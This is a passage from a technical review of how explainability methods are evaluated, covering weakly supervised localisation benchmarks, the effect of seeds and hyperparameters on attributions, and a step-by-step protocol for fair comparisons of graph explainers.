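The original study evaluated the checkpoint with the best localisation score on the validation images. Choe and colleagues later called this inappropriate because localisation scores fluctuate a lot early in training, and they regard an early peak as noise. The journal version uses the last checkpoint throughout.

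Noise may be only part of the explanation. Murtaza and colleagues show a training run on the bird images in which localisation peaks within the first few epochs and then declines, while classification accuracy keeps improving. If that decline is systematic, the early checkpoint is better at finding birds. But someone without bounding boxes can't tell when localisation has peaked, though they can still use the last checkpoint.

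The early checkpoints are also odd choices to explain, because they can be poor classifiers. In the original study, the VGG network chosen for CAM on the bird dataset classified the species correctly in only 26.8% of photographs. Few people would want to use such a classifier, even though its maps may cover the bird well.

### What the boxes and the blob reveal

The few-shot model averaged 75.7, against 64.0 for the best of the six methods. Much of that lead came from the bird dataset, where the model scored 92.0 and the best method averaged 70.8. Every photograph in that dataset contains a bird, so 1,000 boxes are enough to train a good general bird detector. On ImageNet the lead was only 2.5 points.

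In the original comparison, the few-shot model trained on all the labelled images, so none were left for tuning its settings. In the journal version, Choe and colleagues set aside a fifth of those images to choose the settings, then retrained the model on all of them. The few-shot model still led CAM by 7.8 points on average. It overtook CAM with one labelled image per class on the bird dataset and OpenImages, and with three on ImageNet.

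So someone who has bounding boxes and wants more should train a detector on them. A detector can't help someone who needs to explain a classifier, but the result does show how much information the validation boxes contain.

The centred-blob baseline scores 52.3 without using the image, because photographers put objects in the middle. CAM's 63.8 is therefore better read as a gain of 11.5 points over that baseline than as a success rate of nearly two thirds.

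The journal version also tested how well gradient methods locate objects in OpenImages. CAM scored 60.5, integrated gradients 57.5, plain gradients 54.8 and guided backpropagation 54.2, while the blob scored 46.7. These scores don't rank the methods by faithfulness, because a network may recognise a duck by the pond around it, and a faithful map would then highlight the pond. Choe and colleagues blurred the gradient maps heavily because that raised the maps' scores on the labelled validation images. They also reused networks from the CAM evaluation, which may have favoured CAM.

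### Choosing without boxes

The 2020 protocol uses bounding boxes both to choose the model and to set the threshold. Murtaza and colleagues tested how well eight methods do without the boxes on ImageNet and the bird dataset, trying at least 180 hyperparameter settings for each method.

CAM scored 70.40 on the bird images when bounding boxes were used to choose the model, but only 29.37 when the model was chosen by classification accuracy.

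Most of that gap is unrelated to model selection. The lower figure apparently also comes from a different way of setting the threshold, Otsu's method, which splits each map's pixels into two groups that are as uniform as possible. On a map with a sharp peak, it can easily put the bird's head in one group and everything else in the other.

An appendix makes it possible to separate the two effects, using models picked by their results on the test images:

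| How CAM's model was chosen | How the threshold was set | Score on birds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Boxes | 70.40 |
| Classification accuracy | Boxes | 66.98 |
| Classification accuracy | Otsu's method | 32.99 |

Choosing by accuracy lowers the localisation score by about 3 points, and setting the threshold with Otsu's method lowers it by another 34. Both losses matter to someone who needs bounding boxes, but a doctor who looks at a heatmap directly never sets a threshold and so loses only the 3 points. Otsu's method also works particularly poorly with CAM. On ImageNet, the more recent method SAT lost less than half a point with it.

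With the threshold always set by boxes, the same appendix shows what choosing by accuracy costs each method:

| Method | Network | Birds, boxes | Birds, accuracy | ImageNet, boxes | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | ResNet50 | 70.4 | 67.0 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| HaS | ResNet50 | 75.9 | 67.6 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| ACoL | ResNet50 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| ADL | ResNet50 | 76.6 | 67.8 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
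| NL-CCAM | VGG | 65.6 | 64.2 | 60.6 | 58.4 |
| TS-CAM | DeiT-S | 90.2 | 88.4 | 66.8 | 56.4 |
| SCM | DeiT-S | 91.6 | 88.5 | 61.8 | 57.9 |
| SAT | DeiT-S | 92.1 | 79.7 | 70.1 | 64.9 |

These results show the ranking reversal from the second section in real data. On the bird images, HaS, ACoL and ADL beat CAM by 4 to 6 points when models are selected using bounding boxes, but all three are within a point of CAM when models are selected by classification accuracy. The same change moves SAT from first to third on the birds, nearly 9 points behind SCM. On ImageNet, TS-CAM beats CAM by almost 3 points when selection uses boxes and trails it by 5 when it doesn't.

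On the bird images, the four methods that lost the most (8 to 12 points) are the four with extra hyperparameters. Murtaza and colleagues combined those hyperparameters with the shared settings, so they tried more configurations of these methods than of CAM. Using bounding boxes to choose among more configurations would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't hold on ImageNet, where TS-CAM lost the most and has no extra hyperparameters.

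Localisation scores are inflated almost entirely by using box labels to choose models, and much less by choosing them on the test images. When Murtaza and colleagues chose models with boxes on validation images instead of test images, the scores of CAM, HaS, ADL and SAT on bird images fell by less than a point.

### Boxes drawn by software

The pseudo-boxes that Murtaza and colleagues use instead of hand-drawn ones come from three existing tools:

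- Selective search needs no training. It merges neighbouring patches of similar pixels until they form candidate objects.
- A region proposal network has learned from hand-drawn boxes on general photographs to suggest where objects might be.
- CLIP has learned from millions of captioned images. Given the name of the class, it produces a heatmap, and the largest highlighted region becomes the box.

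The first two produce many boxes per image. Murtaza and colleagues keep the highest-scoring fifth, discard boxes that miss the peak of a trained classifier's CAM map, and use the classifier to choose from the rest. The peak is a good guide because it falls inside the true box in 98.7% of the bird validation images and 88% of those from ImageNet.

For CAM on the birds, the results were:

| Source of validation boxes | Average overlap with hand-drawn boxes | Score when they choose only the model | Score when they also set the threshold |
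|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn | – | 70.4 | 69.2 |
| Region proposal network | 71.2% | 70.4 | 68.9 |
| CLIP | 68.8% | 69.8 | 68.0 |
| Selective search | 40.0% | 61.2 | 22.8 |

Using CLIP or the region proposal network in place of hand-drawn boxes gives almost the same score. Selective search is worse for choosing the model and fails badly for setting the threshold. For SAT, the model chosen with selective search scored 91.3, as good as the one chosen with hand-drawn boxes, but the score fell to 28.0 when selective search was also used to set the threshold.

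Choosing a model only requires the pseudo-boxes to rank the candidates correctly, which they can still do if they are wrong in the same way for every candidate. But the threshold determines the size of the predicted boxes, so a consistent error in the pseudo-boxes carries over to them. If a threshold reproduces pseudo-boxes that overlap the true boxes by 40% on average, most of the predicted boxes will fall short of the required 50%.

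Murtaza and colleagues also tested robustness by randomly shifting, stretching and rescaling the hand-drawn boxes. CAM's score held up even under large distortions. But random errors partly cancel over 1,000 images, so this test is weak evidence about a tool like selective search, whose errors can be consistent.

### Are pseudo-boxes free of box labels?

The region proposal network learned from boxes that people drew. Murtaza and colleagues give Pascal VOC and MS-COCO as typical training data, and MS-COCO contains more than 3,000 labelled birds. Using such a network to choose a bird model therefore still depends on box labels, though they come from another dataset. That is legitimate for a user who can download the network, but it doesn't show that localisation works without box supervision.

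CLIP avoids this objection because it learned from captions. But both tools raise another objection, because their boxes can be more accurate than those from the methods they are supposed to help choose. On the birds, the tools' boxes overlap the ground truth by 71% and 69%, compared with 57% for boxes from CAM's chosen model. On ImageNet, CLIP's boxes reach 64%, more than any of the eight methods. The tools were scored on validation images and the methods on test images, but the differences on the birds are large. Someone who only wants boxes could use CLIP's directly instead of choosing among the methods.

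Pseudo-boxes are easier to justify when the user needs a map from a particular classifier. Even then, they favour maps that cover the whole object, which is the wrong criterion for auditing a network that relies on water. They also depend on tools suited to the subject. A tool trained on everyday photographs may help little with tissue samples, and our chemist would need a separate source of knowledge about toxic groups.

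### Better methods or better networks?

The apparent leap from about 75 to 90 on the birds in the table above coincides with a change of network as well as method. TS-CAM, SCM and SAT all use DeiT-S, a transformer, which is a network that relates every patch of an image to every other patch. The older methods use convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels.

In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) changed only the network, applying plain CAM to RepLKNet, a newer convolutional network that processes larger areas of the image in each step. This combination scored 90.99 on the bird images, compared with 73.2 for CAM with ResNet. CAM, which dates from 2016, can evidently match the transformers when used with the right network.

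Yasuki and Taki fine-tuned six pre-trained versions of RepLKNet, each with and without extra data augmentation. The twelve scores ranged from 55.6 to 87.5 and averaged 70.2, which is lower than the ResNet figure. Versions trained on larger datasets tended to do worse. The 90.99 score came from training the best of the six versions for 100 epochs instead of 400 and taking the better of the checkpoints saved every 50 epochs. A user without bounding boxes would have had no obvious reason to pick that one.

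Comparisons on the same network are more informative about the methods. With DeiT-S on ImageNet, SAT beats TS-CAM by 3.4 points when models are selected using bounding boxes and by 8.5 when they are selected by accuracy, so some of the progress on ImageNet looks real. On the bird dataset, SAT leads by 2 points with boxes and trails by almost 9 without them. SCM, which also uses DeiT-S, scores below the 2016 baseline on ImageNet.

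The published bird scores were even higher. SAT's designers reported 98.45, compared with 92.14 in the re-run. Murtaza and colleagues note that SAT's public code uses the test set for validation. This alone can't explain the difference, because their own 92.14 also comes from a model chosen using the test images.

### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*TeD-Loc* (2025), a method that learns from CLIP, still follows the 2020 protocol's data splits and its practice of scoring maps over many thresholds. The paper also separates two versions of a rival method, one that has to predict the class of each test image and one that receives the true class, which is another label that a user may not have.

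Hand-set thresholds are also still used. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) draws boxes on radar images by keeping pixels above 45% of the map's maximum. A 30% threshold included too much background in the box, and the paper acknowledges that a fixed threshold may work poorly for some images.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) points out that the popular medical imaging dataset ChestX-ray14 has no validation set with boxes, so anyone who tuned a localisation method on it tuned on the test boxes. The paper compares standard attribution maps with a control that knows only where each condition usually appears in the chest, much like the centred blob. The maps beat this control on only two to four of seven findings. The paper also warns against dividing the overlap by the area of the predicted box alone, because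 a method can then score higher by drawing smaller boxes.

*Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Each of a model's many layers can supply an attribution map, and the paper proposes a rule for choosing the layer without labels. It compares this rule with baselines that do use labels, tuning them on 315 of 600 phrases that describe objects in photographs and keeping the other 285 for evaluation. The paper also marks every analysis added after the method and protocol were fixed.

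## How much explanations vary with seeds and hyperparameters

When Miao and colleagues re-ran PGExplainer on Mutag with ten networks, its explanation AUC had a standard deviation of 17 points. This variation reflects both differences between the networks and randomness in the explainer, and separating the two requires a more controlled comparison.

### Four sources of variation

Someone who repeats an analysis can change four things:

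- The data split. A new split changes the examples the model learns from, and usually also the examples being explained.
- Model training. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples, and hyperparameters affect which model comes out.
- The explainer's own randomness. LIME perturbs the input at random, and SHAP usually fills in missing features from a random sample of other rows. Plain gradients involve no randomness.
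- The explainer's settings, such as the number of samples or the reference input.

If the model, the input and the settings stay the same, any difference between two explanations is the explainer's error. A difference caused by changing the settings may not be an error. Taking more samples only makes an estimate more precise, but changing the reference input changes what is being estimated.

If models rely on different features, their explanations can differ without any fault in the explainer. But this variation is a reason to doubt a biologist who trains one model and presents its top genes as a finding about the disease.

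### Dividing the variance

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a formula that separates the model's part from the explainer's. Let $R$ be the score of one feature, $\theta$ the trained model and $\xi$ the explainer's random draws, which are independent of $\theta$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_\xi[R\mid\theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(R\mid\theta)\big]$$

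The first term is the variance between models, after averaging out the explainer's randomness. The second is the average variance within a model.

As an invented example, suppose three networks classify the review "the service was painfully slow", and for each network the explainer gives "slow" one of two equally likely scores (in hundredths):

| Network | Possible scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
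| A | 24 or 28 | 26 | 4 |
| B | 18 or 22 | 20 | 4 |
| C | 10 or 18 | 14 | 16 |

The three means have a variance of 24, and the variances within the networks average 8. These add up to 32, the variance of all six scores, so three quarters of the variation comes from differences between the networks.

Averaging four explainer runs on each network would reduce the 8 to 2 but leave the 24 unchanged. Averaging one run from each of four independently trained networks would reduce the total from 32 to 8. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that averaging over networks helped much more than averaging over runs on one network.

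Separating the variance between networks from the variance between explainer runs on the same network takes at least two runs per network, because a single run per network gives only the total. With $k$ runs per network, each network's mean still contains some explainer noise, so the variance of these means overstates the between-network variance by the explainer variance divided by $k$. A researcher can estimate that excess and subtract it.

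### Stable averages of unstable explanations

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how much heatmaps change with an explainer's seed and settings while the classifier stays fixed. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, two of them ordinary networks and two "robust" versions trained to ignore tiny adversarial changes to the pixels.

LIME divides a photograph into patches called superpixels and greys out random sets of them. On an ordinary ResNet, changing only LIME's seed produced maps with an average structural similarity of 0.56, where identical maps score 1. The maps' accuracy scores also varied across seeds. For a typical photograph, the error in locating the object had a standard deviation of 0.16, against an average error of 0.30. The insertion score varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.04 around an average of 0.72.

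Settings can matter even for a method with no randomness. Sliding Patch covers one square of a photograph at a time and records how far the prediction falls. Bansal and colleagues tried it on a picture of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide. Patches up to 29 pixels wide gave a blank map, because the classifier could still recognise the ball with a small piece missing. On a ball 19 pixels wide, large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball. A user who doesn't know the object's size can't know which patch size is right.

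The classifier also affected how unstable the explanations were. Accuracy scores varied 2.4 times less for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones, so a seed test on one network may not apply to another.

Averaging over a dataset hides most of the variation across seeds, because a new seed gives some photographs better maps and others worse ones, and the changes mostly cancel. If the seed affects each photograph independently, the average insertion score over 1,735 photographs has a standard deviation of only about $0.04/\sqrt{1735}$, or 0.001.

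Changing a hyperparameter can make most maps better or worse at once, so its effect doesn't cancel out when scores are averaged over a dataset. When Bansal and colleagues changed the number of superpixels in LIME, the average insertion score varied 130 times as much as when they changed the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, which learns a mask step by step, changing the number of steps had 74 times the effect of changing the seed. They say in their abstract that dataset averages don't reflect how sensitive explanations are to hyperparameters, but their results support this only for seeds.

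A later experiment seems at first to contradict them. In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested versions of their own attribution method with three seeds on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The insertion and deletion scores barely changed, and the researchers concluded that the method gives stable and reliable attributions.

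Both results can be true, because Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared averages over the dataset. Even if their individual maps varied as much as LIME's, the average insertion score over 1,000 photographs would have a standard deviation of only about 0.0013, so their test can't distinguish a stable explainer from an unstable one. It also used fixed networks, so it doesn't measure variation between models.

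The same reasoning applies to training seeds. *The Attribution Impossibility* compares the SHAP values $\varphi_j(f,x)$ of feature $j$ across models $f$ and inputs $x$. If the inputs stay the same and only the seed changes, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}_x[|\varphi_j|]\big) \le \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_f(|\varphi_j|)\big]$$

A feature's average importance over a dataset varies no more than its importance for single inputs does on average. If the average is unstable, explanations of single inputs are too, but they can also be unstable when the average is stable.

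### When SHAP disagrees with itself

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the training seed and the explainer seed separately. They used two small tabular datasets, on German credit applicants and diabetes, and two with about 45,000 rows each, on income and financial distress. The explainer seed determined which 100 background rows SHAP used to fill in missing features, a sample size common in SHAP's tutorials.

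In one example, a network rejected a loan applicant with high confidence. In one run of SHAP, the top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run on the same network and applicant, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. An applicant reapplying for the loan would get completely different advice from the two runs.

On the small datasets, the models generally caused more of the disagreement than the explainer did, probably because networks trained on a few hundred rows differ more from one another. On the large datasets, the explainer caused more of it. More training data may therefore make the models more alike without making the explainer more consistent. In that case, the easiest remedy is a larger background sample.

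The amount of disagreement also depends on the measure. On the financial distress data, the distance between two lists of scores almost never exceeded a randomised reference level. Yet with one type of network, the most important feature differed in 43% of the pairs of runs. Small changes can reorder features whose scores are nearly equal. Applicants who receive only a ranked list of reasons from a lender would not see that the top reasons were almost tied.

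Using a fixed summary of the data as background, made by grouping similar rows, greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations were often further from those computed with the full background. For a decision tree on the financial distress data, the top three features differed from the full-background result by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random background samples. Hwang and colleagues note that the summary defines a different Shapley value, so the explanations are not necessarily wrong. A seed test can't detect this difference because the explanations are consistent between runs.

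### Equally accurate models with different explanations

In statistics, the Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that perform a task equally well but solve it in different ways. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) studied how it affects five attribution methods. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 larger networks on news articles. Within each dataset, every network was trained on the same examples in the same order, so only the initial weights differed.

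The networks whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best made almost identical predictions, but their explanations of the same inputs differed widely under most combinations of method and measure. A user therefore can't reuse one network's explanations for another, even if the two have the same design and nearly the same outputs. If a company retrains its model, it may have to give customers new reasons for decisions that haven't changed.

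Before comparing networks, Müller and colleagues checked how many samples or steps each explainer needed for its results to settle. The number varied by network. On the news data, 25 steps of integrated gradients were enough for one network, while two others needed 300. Müller and colleagues conclude that users should tune these settings for every model. Users can do this without explanation labels by checking whether more samples or steps still change the result.

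The defaults in the Captum library, 25 samples for KernelSHAP and 50 for LIME, were too low for many of the networks. On a table of 34 features, repeated KernelSHAP explanations differed by an average distance of about 100,000 with 25 samples, compared with 0.13 with 125. KernelSHAP fits a regression with one coefficient per feature, and 25 samples can't determine 34 coefficients. With that default, almost all of the measured difference between networks would have been explainer error.

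### A gene panel that follows the grid

Gene studies often deal with unstable explanations by averaging them over many models and publishing the top genes as a panel. Bensmail (2026) tested this practice in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, using models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways and fitted 100 logistic regressions on each split.

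Within a split, only the hyperparameter $C$ changed. It sets how weakly regularisation penalises large weights, and it ranged from 0.001 (very strong penalty) to 1,000 (very weak). For given data and $C$, this kind of logistic regression has exactly one best solution, so the seed has no effect on the model. SHAP is also deterministic here, so the explanations would not vary across seeds.

The average accuracy was 98.4%, and the strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. But they relied on partly different genes. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly regularised models, and in none for the weakly regularised ones. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for the strongly regularised models and 87 for the weakly regularised ones. The genes' rankings changed gradually with $C$, and most of the change happened between values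 that researchers commonly try.

Bensmail then simulated researchers who each draw ten splits, try ten values of $C$ on each, average the 100 explanations and report the top 50 genes. With a conventional grid from 0.01 to 10, an average of 41 of the 50 reported genes were also in the top 50 of a single fitted model. The grid largely determined which model that was. When Bensmail moved a grid of fixed width along the range of $C$, the closest model moved with it, with a rank correlation of 0.92 over 350 simulated researchers:

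| Centre of the grid | $C$ of the closest model (median) | Share of 11 genes specific to the strongest regularisation | Share of 4 genes specific to weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.316 (conventional grid) | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 simulated reports from the conventional grid. Only one of the grid's ten values is in the most strongly regularised part of the range, so the other nine outweigh it.

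The choice of grid could change which experiments a laboratory runs. If the laboratory sets aside the 25 genes that models across the range share and follows up the next ten, the lists of ten from grids centred at 0.01 and 10 have only 2.4 genes in common on average, although the grids' mean accuracies differ by just 0.06 points.

Explainer noise can't account for these results, since the rank correlation was 0.89 with deterministic SHAP explanations. Within each split, the patients were the same and only $C$ changed, so this is also a rare case in which the cause of the variation is certain. It is less clear how often the problem occurs in practice, because Bensmail studied one task and didn't test choosing a single $C$ by cross-validation. The strongly regularised models were slightly more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits, so choosing by accuracy might favour strong regularisation, which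 the conventional grid neglects. The study also doesn't establish that HMGCS2 is a better finding than CCK.

By contrast, gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, gave nearly the same explanation for every seed when trained on the same data. Neural networks mostly agreed too, but in 79 splits, about 3 in 100 networks on average had SHAP scores pointing the opposite way. Those networks were as accurate as the others, and LIME didn't separate the two groups.

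The variance between models warrants caution because SHAP was explaining the network's raw score for one class. Adding the same quantity to the raw scores of both classes leaves the probabilities unchanged but can reverse the attributions. Two networks that make identical predictions may therefore get opposite explanations. Explaining the probabilities instead avoids this problem.

### A panel that matches no model

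Bensmail also rebuilt a published workflow that predicts whether a tumour will resist radiation, using 915 tumour samples and about 22,800 genes. Refitting it on 20 resamples of the patients gave models with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.88. Any two refits shared only about nine of their top 50 genes.

Averaging the 20 explanations still produces a list of 50 genes that looks like any other. No refit had more than 23 of them in its own top 50, and no gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 refits. (The list comes from the refits and is not the panel that the original study published.)

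Each refit was explained on its own test patients, so the disagreement could have come from explaining different people. Bensmail separated the two causes using patients who appeared in more than one test set. The measure is the number of genes two top-50 lists share, divided by the number that appear in either:

| Comparison, with 40 patients per explanation | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same model, different patients | 0.89 |
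| Different models, same patients | 0.11 |
| Different models, different patients | 0.10 |

Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore between models. But the refits were also trained on different patients' data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training data from that of randomness in training. Fitting several models with different seeds on the same resample would separate the two.

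### What averaging preserves and loses

Averaging explanations across models works well when each model gives a noisy version of the same answer. Chen and colleagues found that it helped with networks that classify electrical power disturbances. They slid a patch along the voltage signal to find the parts that mattered. The average over an ensemble of networks matched the known location of the disturbance better than one network's explanation did, although the improvement depended on the type of disturbance.

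The average can also be a faithful explanation of the ensemble, the model that averages the individual models' outputs. With a linear attribution method, the average of the attributions for ten models is exactly the attribution for their ensemble, so someone who makes predictions with the ensemble can use the averaged explanation. This equality doesn't hold for Bensmail's panels, because the simulated researchers rescaled each explanation to the same length before averaging. They also never built the ensemble or tested its accuracy.

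Averaging scores across models hides features that matter a lot to only a few of them. Suppose gene P scores 0.9 in two models out of ten and 0 in the rest, while gene Q scores 0.3 in all ten. P averages 0.18 and Q averages 0.30, so Q ranks higher. But this ranking depends on how many models of each kind the researcher happened to train. If P had scored 0.9 in five of the ten, it would average 0.45 and rank first. Positive and negative scores can also cancel, so a gene that matters to every model may average near zero.

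The average may also combine genes in a way that no single model does. In Bensmail's simulation, 43 of 50 researchers reported a panel that covered the typical genes of strong and weak regularisation more fully than any of the 100 models they had averaged. Every gene on the panel had support from at least one model, but no model had the whole panel as its explanation.

A common alternative is to keep only the genes that recur in the top 50 of many models. Requiring a gene to appear in 70% of the models left about 24 genes, none of them among the 11 specific to the strongest regularisation. Lowering the threshold to 30% recovered 46% of those 11 genes, compared with 36% for an averaged panel of the same length. Combining logistic regressions, neural networks and boosted trees didn't help, because genes specific to one kind of model then recurred even less often.

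Bensmail recommends reporting the grid along with the largest share of the panel found in any one model. That share was 0.84 for the tumour panels and 0.46 for the radiation panel, both with SHAP. Computing this share requires no explanation labels or further training.

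## A fair re-evaluation, step by step

Suppose a team wants to find out which of four graph explainers would work best for the chemist: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, integrated gradients or GSAT. Unlike the chemist, the team has molecules with marked toxic groups. A fair comparison uses the marks to score the explanations, but not to make any choice that the chemist would have to make without them. The procedure below has eight steps.

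### 1. State which labels the user has

The team should first write down what data and hardware the intended user has, for example "5,000 molecules with measured toxicity, no marked groups, one graphics card". It can then check every later choice against that description.

The protocol changes if the user has some marked data. A laboratory with 50 marked molecules may use them to choose settings, as long as every method gets the same 50. The comparison should then include a model trained directly on those molecules, because in object localisation a model trained directly on boxes beat the methods that used them only for tuning. Murtaza and colleagues also allow boxes drawn by software, because tools that anyone can download count as available.

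The team should also write down what the user wants to know, because marked toxic groups suit the chemist but not someone auditing a particular network.

### 2. Fix the score and the selection rules in advance

The first step is to choose the final score, because the methods' ranking can depend on it. In the LRI study, Miao and colleagues compared explanations of molecules using a network called EGNN. The adapted PGExplainer and LRI-Bernoulli had almost the same explanation AUC, 90.0 and 90.6. But 86% of PGExplainer's top five atoms were labelled, compared with 72% of LRI-Bernoulli's. A team that chose the score after seeing these results could have reported either a tie or a clear win for PGExplainer.

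The next step is to set the selection criterion and the checkpoint rule, including how to break ties. Networks trained on BA-2Motifs reach about 100% accuracy, so many checkpoints can tie on accuracy. Miao and colleagues broke ties by taking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Without such a rule, a team could pick the tied checkpoint with the best explanations and still truthfully say it had chosen by accuracy.

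By default, every method should follow the same rules. This can be unfair, because validation accuracy partly tests GSAT's explanations but not PGExplainer's. Choosing by accuracy also penalises any method whose explanations are best long before accuracy peaks, as can happen in localisation.

For the chemist, part of this unfairness is a real difference between the methods. If nobody can tell when to stop training PGExplainer, that is a good reason to prefer GSAT. But a common rule may also keep a method from using a better label-free rule that suits only that method, such as stopping PGExplainer after the 30 epochs its designers used. The team can allow each method one rule of its own, written down beforehand with a reason, and also report the results under the common rule. The team must not choose a method's own rule by looking at explanation scores on the datasets in the comparison.

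### 3. Give every method the same search budget

The team has to decide whether "the same" means the same number of tries or the same computing time. On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, Miao and colleagues needed about 150 hours to train the rival model IB-subgraph once and about 15 minutes to train GSAT. With equal computing time, GSAT would get about 600 tries for each try of IB-subgraph. An equal number of tries is the better default for comparing what the methods can do, but a chemist with one graphics card also needs to know how long each method takes to train.

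Drawing 30 random hyperparameter settings from each method's full range gives every method the same number of tries, whereas trying every combination on a grid gives more tries to methods with more hyperparameters. A method with nothing to tune doesn't have to use its 30 tries.

Even when every method gets the same search budget, the comparison covers only that budget. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) recommend reporting the expected best validation score for every budget up to the number of tries made. This takes no extra training, because one can calculate from those tries what a smaller search would have found on average.

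For explanations, the calculation needs one change. The chemist will choose by a label-free criterion, so the curve should show the explanation AUC of the setting that this criterion picks. Rank all $B$ settings by the criterion, best first, and let $Q_k$ be the explanation AUC of the setting in position $k$. If someone tries $n$ of the $B$ settings at random, the expected explanation AUC of their choice is

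$$E_n = \sum_{k=1}^{B-n+1} \frac{\binom{B-k}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\,Q_k$$

The fraction is the probability that setting $k$ is among the $n$ and no higher-ranked setting is.

As an invented example, take five settings with validation accuracies of 91, 90, 89, 87 and 84%, and explanation AUCs of 70, 82, 78, 60 and 55 in the same order:

| Settings tried | Expected AUC, choosing by accuracy | Expected AUC, choosing by explanation labels |
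|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| 3 | 74.4 | 79.6 |
| 4 | 72.4 | 81.2 |
| 5 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

In this example, selecting by accuracy rules out the two bad settings, so a short search helps. A longer search is more likely to find the most accurate setting, which gives worse explanations than the next two most accurate settings. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would advise the chemist to keep searching. A real curve needs many more than five settings, and two methods' curves may cross.

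### 4. Train a new network for every seed and share it

For each seed, the team should train a new network, choose its checkpoint by validation accuracy, and apply every post-hoc method to that network. Using many networks keeps the result from depending on one lucky network. Because the methods share each network, one that is hard to explain lowers all their scores. GSAT has to train its own model, but it can use the same data split and seed.

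Each seed should also get a new data split. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much random choices change the test scores of ordinary prediction models. The choice of data usually affected scores more than the initial weights did. They advise varying as many of these choices as possible together, because the next user will differ in all of them. The splits overlap, however, so results from different seeds aren't fully independent, and intervals calculated from them are somewhat too narrow.

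### 5. Include random and trivial explanations

Comparing a method's score with that of a random ranking shows whether the method does better than chance. In the LRI study's protein data, 45% of the amino acids in a random top 20 are labelled. The adapted PGExplainer got 43% when applied to one of the three types of network, which might look like partial success without the random figure.

Controls can also point to faults. On one of the particle datasets, the adapted GNNExplainer had an explanation AUC of 30.0 with a standard deviation of only 0.4. A result so consistently below chance can't be noise. Reversing the ranking would give 70, so anyone rerunning the evaluation should check whether the scores have the wrong sign or the network relies on the unlabelled points. A rival interpretable model, PointMask, scored 50.00 on the protein data with EGNN, with a standard deviation of 0.00.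 It probably gave every amino acid the same score, which would mean that it failed to train and that the result doesn't measure how well the method explains.

Trivial explanations use the input but not the model, like the edge filters and centred blobs in the image studies. For molecules, the team could rank atoms by how rare their element is in the dataset. On Mutag, this ranking might do quite well because it would put the nitrogen and oxygen of an NO₂ group above the surrounding carbon. An explainer that can't beat this ranking is of little use to the chemist.

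### 6. Open the test labels once

The team should score the explanations on the test molecules only after settling every choice and running the final script. Each time the team sees test scores before then, it can adapt to them, even without meaning to. Someone outside the team could hold the labels and return the scores.

The team also needs known answers to find faults in its code. It can get these from planted motifs or hand-built networks, without using the real labels. If it discovers a fault after opening the test labels, it should fix the fault, say when it did so, and publish the scores from before and after.

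### 7. Report every seed and compare in pairs

These are invented explanation AUCs for two post-hoc methods on the same ten networks:

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 64 | 79 | 78 | 50 | 74 | 86 | 81 | 89 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Method B | 58 | 81 | 62 | 47 | 85 | 74 | 60 | 88 | 52 | 73 | 68 |
| Difference | 6 | −2 | 16 | 3 | −11 | 12 | 21 | 1 | 10 | −6 | 5 |

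The differences have a standard deviation of 10.0. For ten pairs, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.26, from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. The interval for the mean difference is

$$5.0 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{10.0}{\sqrt{10}} = 5.0 \pm 7.1$$

or −2.1 to 12.1. Method A may be 12 points better or 2 points worse, so these ten networks don't settle which method is better. They don't show that the methods are equal either.

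Treating the rows as two unrelated groups would widen the interval to 5.0 ± 12.4, because the interval would then include the large differences between networks. The team would need about three and a half times as many networks to make up for the loss of pairing. Comparing only each method's best network would give 89 against 88 and hide the 5-point average difference.

Bouthillier and colleagues also suggest reporting how often one method beats the other, and propose 75% as the level at which an improvement matters. Method A wins on seven of the ten networks. With so few networks, the true share of wins could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

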